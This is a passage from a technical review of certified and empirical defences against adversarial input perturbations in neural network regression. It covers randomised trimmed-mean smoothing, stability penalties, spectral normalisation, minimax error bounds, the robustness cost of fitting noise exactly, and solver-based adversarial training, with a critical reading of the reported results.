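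The computations used in provable defences for classifiers carry over easily to regression, since a classifier's scores are real numbers too. Nguyen and Raff doubted that the defences themselves would carry over, because those defences aim for no change in the prediction. For regression, someone has to decide how much change is acceptable.

### Randomised smoothing

Unlike the methods above, which need the network's weights, randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design. Its certificate applies to a new predictor that combines the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. The original network stays as vulnerable as before.

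In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) run the network on $n$ copies of the input, each with its own Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For each output, they sort the $n$ results, discard a share $\alpha$ at each end and average the rest. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches one half it becomes the median.

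The trimming is there because a regression output may have no upper or lower limit. If 49 noisy runs estimate an arrival delay of about 5 minutes and one run returns 10,000 minutes, the mean is about 205 minutes. Earlier work on smoothing with averages assumed bounded outputs to avoid this problem.

The user first chooses an acceptable range around the reference output, such as 5 metres either side of a camera's position. Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the probability that a single noisy run at the clean input gives an acceptable result. If an attacker shifts the input by an l2 distance of $s$, that probability is still at least

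$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-s/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by $s/\sigma$ standard deviations, and the formula covers the least favourable arrangement of acceptable inputs. With $p_A=0.99$ and a shift of $1.04\sigma$, a single run is still acceptable at least 90% of the time.

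The trimmed mean is certain to be acceptable if the number of bad runs is no larger than the number discarded at each end. Trimming then removes every bad run, even if they all lie on the same side, and an average of acceptable values is acceptable. The binomial distribution gives the probability of having that few bad runs. With 50 runs that are each acceptable 90% of the time, it is 94% for $\alpha=0.15$ and 99% for $\alpha=0.2$. Without trimming, the proof requires all 50 runs to be acceptable, which has a probability of 0.5%.

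Suppose the user wants the final prediction to be acceptable with probability $P$, and write $q_P$ for the single-run probability that this requires. The certified budget is then

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sigma}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(q_P)\Big)$$

for $d$ inputs and any $p\ge2$. If $P$ and $p_A$ are both 99%, a single noisy run has a certified budget of zero, while the trimmed mean of 50 runs with $\alpha=0.2$ has an l2 budget of about $1.04\sigma$.

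For l-infinity, the formula divides the l2 budget by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. With four inputs, this halves the budget, but a picture of 480 by 854 pixels has at least 409,920 values, so its budget is divided by at least 640. The theorem doesn't cover l1 budgets, but the l2 certificate also holds for an l1 budget of the same size, because a perturbation's l2 norm is never larger than its l1 norm. A method designed for l1 might certify a larger budget.

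### How strong is the smoothing guarantee?

The guarantee holds with probability $P$ over the random noise. With $P=0.8$, as in some of the experiments, up to one prediction in five may fall outside the acceptable range, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may eventually get such a failure. The probability also applies to each output separately, so if each of three position coordinates is acceptable with probability 0.8, all three may be acceptable as little as 40% of the time.

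The probability $p_A$ is an estimate. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested a network that predicts a camera's position from a picture, using 1,633 pictures of three scenes from Cambridge. They estimated $p_A$ from 100 noisy runs at 75% confidence, so the stated lower limit may be too high in up to a quarter of cases. Using many more runs and a higher confidence level would bring the result closer to a proof.

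Smoothing with $\alpha=0.35$ and ten runs lowered the certified median error at every attack size tested. This score adds a 1.5-metre penalty to the position error whenever the attack exceeds the certified budget, so it isn't a proved limit on the error in metres. Some pictures had no certificate, often because of poor lighting or an obstructed view.

The certified budgets are also small. For the Great Court scene, $\sigma$ was 0.05 and the acceptable range was 5 metres. These settings limit the certified l2 budget to about 0.09, even if all 100 noisy runs are acceptable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value by one brightness level has an l2 size of at least 2.5.

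The paper also compares the certificates with perturbations of a simple two-input function. The smoothed predictions were acceptable almost every time, but the perturbations were random, which made the test easy.

### Training a network to be less sensitive

Networks can also be trained so that attacks have less effect. Nguyen and Raff add a stability penalty to the training loss. They move each training input at random within a ball whose radius depends on the distance to the nearest other record, and penalise the squared change in the output. The penalty applies only if the output changes by more than the difference between the two records' targets, which leaves the network some freedom to respond to its inputs.

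They compared it with a penalty on the l1 norm of the loss gradient and with a loss function that gives outliers less weight. Each network has one hidden layer, and each figure below is the average of six training runs. The attack takes ten steps under an l-infinity budget of 0.1. The entries are mean squared errors before and after the attack:

| Target | No defence | Stability penalty | Gradient penalty |
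|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 → 48.9 | 14.8 → 25.0 | 13.2 → 37.3 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 → 2,010 | 252 → 287 | 1,760 → 1,910 |
| Position of CT slices | 94 → 522 | 145 → 321 | 102 → 376 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 → 0.322 | 0.062 → 0.251 | 0.072 → 0.157 |
| Ship compressor decay | 0.00034 → 0.0173 | 0.00031 → 0.0118 | 0.00036 → 0.0142 |
| Ship turbine decay | 0.00014 → 0.0132 | 0.00016 → 0.0127 | 0.00015 → 0.0133 |

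The stability penalty had the lowest average error under attack on five of the six targets. Its clearest success was on Boston, where the attack added 34.2 to the error without a defence and 10.2 with the penalty, while the clean error barely changed. On the turbine data, the difference was far smaller than the variation between training runs.

On the murder data, most of the improvement came from lower error on clean inputs. The penalty cut that error by a factor of seven, which suggests that the undefended network had fitted the data badly. The attack raised the error by 14% with the penalty and by 9% without it.

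The gradient penalty performed best on the malware data, but only after the researchers tuned its strength to 29 times the usual value. Its error under the ten-step attack was 0.157, which isn't the worst case because the one-step attack raised the error to 0.169. The ten-step attack should raise the error at least as much, so it probably got stuck before reaching a larger error.

Gupta and colleagues tested spectral normalisation, which limits the l2 norm of every layer during training. To keep the Lipschitz constant of a network with $m$ layers below a target $L$, it keeps each layer's norm below $\sqrt[m]{L}$. At the larger of their two l2 budgets, the average output changes were:

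| Data set | Budget | Ordinary training | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.2 | 0.0080 | 0.0077 |
| Red wine | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Abalone | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Flights | 0.2 | 0.0240 | 0.0175 |

The method reduced sensitivity by a factor of seven in the wine network and three in the abalone network, but hardly at all in the power plant network, perhaps because that network's norms were already near the limit. The paper doesn't give the values of $L$, so readers can't turn these results into certificates.

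### Does a flatter network fit worse?

A constant output would earn a perfect certificate but is useless, so a smaller change under attack means little without the clean error.

Nguyen and Raff found that their penalty lowered the error under attack on the CT data but raised the clean error by about half, from 94 to 145. When they combined all three defences on the malware data, the error under attack was 0.194, but the clean error almost tripled, from 0.067 to 0.181. The malware score lies between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The clean error varied widely between training runs, so some of the networks probably gave almost the same output for every input.

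Gupta and colleagues don't report the clean error of their normalised networks. This omission matters for the wine result, where a change of 0.03 at a budget of 0.2 implies an average gradient length of about 0.15. If the inputs were uncorrelated and the network nearly linear, its predictions would vary by only about 0.15 quality points from wine to wine on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with about 1 for the ordinary network. The normalised network may have lost useful information, or the ordinary one may have fitted noise, and only the clean error could distinguish these explanations.

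### What any method can achieve

Peng and Yang asked in 2025 how small the error under attack can be for the best possible method. They assume a true function of known smoothness $\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ means a smoother function, and $n$ noisy training records with $d$ inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker can move a new input by up to $r$. The smallest mean squared error that any method can guarantee for every such function, known as the minimax error, is of the order

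$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The first term arises because the true function itself can change by about $r^{\min(1,\beta)}$ over the inputs the attacker can reach. The second is the usual error from learning from limited data.

For example, with $\beta=2$, four inputs and 10,000 records, the second term is 0.01, ignoring constant factors, and the first reaches the same size at $r=0.1$. Much smaller attacks hardly change what is achievable. With a million records, the second term falls to 0.001, but an attack of 0.1 still contributes 0.01, so a hundred times more data only reduces the total from 0.02 to 0.011.

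The rate is the same for l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, because converting between the norms introduces a factor that depends only on $d$, and such constants don't affect the rate. They would still matter a great deal for a network with thousands of inputs.

Peng and Yang also construct a method that achieves this rate. It divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial to the records around each cell's centre. When the attack is strong, the method widens the area it takes records from in proportion to $r$, so that predictions vary less across the inputs the attacker can reach.

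### The cost of fitting noise exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training targets almost perfectly, including the noise. Without an attacker, this isn't necessarily harmful, because some methods that fit every target exactly still achieve the best possible convergence rate. Their fitted functions spike to reach the noisy targets, but the spikes can be so narrow that new inputs almost never land on one.

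An attacker can move an input to a spike in the fitted function. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that fitting the training data exactly adds a third term to the minimax error. This term is of the order of the average largest squared noise among the training records within the attacker's reach. For small attacks it is about $nr^d$, which is roughly the chance that at least one record is within reach. Once a record is usually within reach, the term stops shrinking as $n$ grows.

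More data can then make the network less robust. With one input and $r=0.01$, an attacker who can move the input either way can reach about two of 100 evenly spread records, or about 200 of 10,000. If the noise is Gaussian, the largest error among two records averages about 1.1 standard deviations in size, and the largest among 200 averages about 3.

Their simulations show the effect on the function $x^3-x$ with 80 noisy records. The attacker can move the input by 0.05, and the entries are median squared errors over 100 repetitions:

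| Method | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no exact fitting | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, forced to within 0.3 of every target | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial that fits every target exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer ReLU network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first two methods are equally accurate on clean inputs, but under attack the second method's error is about three times the first's. The network's figures are less certain, with a standard error of 2.155 under attack.

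Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make a network that fits noisy targets this closely optimally robust. Their conclusion doesn't apply to networks trained with earlier stopping or a strong enough penalty, because a fit can leave errors on the order of $\sqrt{\log n}$ without worsening the minimax rate. The extra term also disappears when the targets contain no noise, which is nearly the case for networks trained on the output of a numerical solver.

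The theory helps explain why flattening a network has mixed results. Penalizing steepness can improve both clean accuracy and robustness when the network is steep because it has fitted noise, but it makes the fit worse when the true function is steep.

### Training against a solver

For simulation networks, a solver can provide the correct answer to every changed input, so training need not make the network flat. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* repeatedly attacks the current network, runs the solver on the attacked inputs and trains the network on the results:

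$$\min_T\;\text{average over } x \text{ of}\;\max_{\|e\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|T(x+e)-S(x+e)\| .$$

If the solver's answer changes sharply with the input, the network learns to reproduce that change. Keeping the old answer as the training target would teach the network to ignore a real physical change.

The paper reports that this training clearly improved both clean accuracy and robustness on standard fluid and flow problems. Training was also more efficient when the attacks made fuller use of the solver, including its derivatives. For flow through a porous material, training with attacks based only on whether the network's output satisfied the equation was much less effective than training with attacks that used the solver's answers.

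A Lipschitz certificate doesn't account for whether a network's output changes in step with the solver's. If the network and the solver both have slope 2 and agree everywhere, their difference is always zero. But separate limits on the two still allow them to move apart by $4\varepsilon$, because the limits don't rule out movement in opposite directions. A useful certificate here would have to bound the derivative of the difference between the network and the solver.

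Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, combine two defences for a network that predicts the solution of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, from 64 starting values. The attacker adds a smooth bump up to 0.3 high and searches for the worst height and position. The first defence is a denoiser that compresses the 64 values to 32 numbers, expands them again and blends the result with the original input. The second finds the bumps that currently do the most damage and adds training examples with those bumps, using a solver's answer for each.

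All five versions below used 600 solver runs, and the attacked error is measured against the solver's answer to the changed input:

| Training data and network | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs, standard network | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Smooth inputs and random bumps, standard network | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth inputs, network with denoiser | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Smooth inputs and targeted bumps, standard network | 1.69% | 1.74% |
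| Smooth inputs and targeted bumps, network with denoiser | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Random bumps alone removed most of the damage, at a small cost in clean accuracy, and targeted bumps improved both errors.

If both columns use the same inputs, the worst error under attack should be at least the clean error of 1.21%, because a bump of height zero is allowed. The last row shows a lower error under attack, so either the search missed stronger bumps or the columns use different inputs. Roy and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. An attacker who could change all 64 values freely might also do more damage. For bumps alone, a nearly complete check is feasible, because 64 positions and 61 heights make 3,904 combinations per input, each needing one run of the network and one of the solver.
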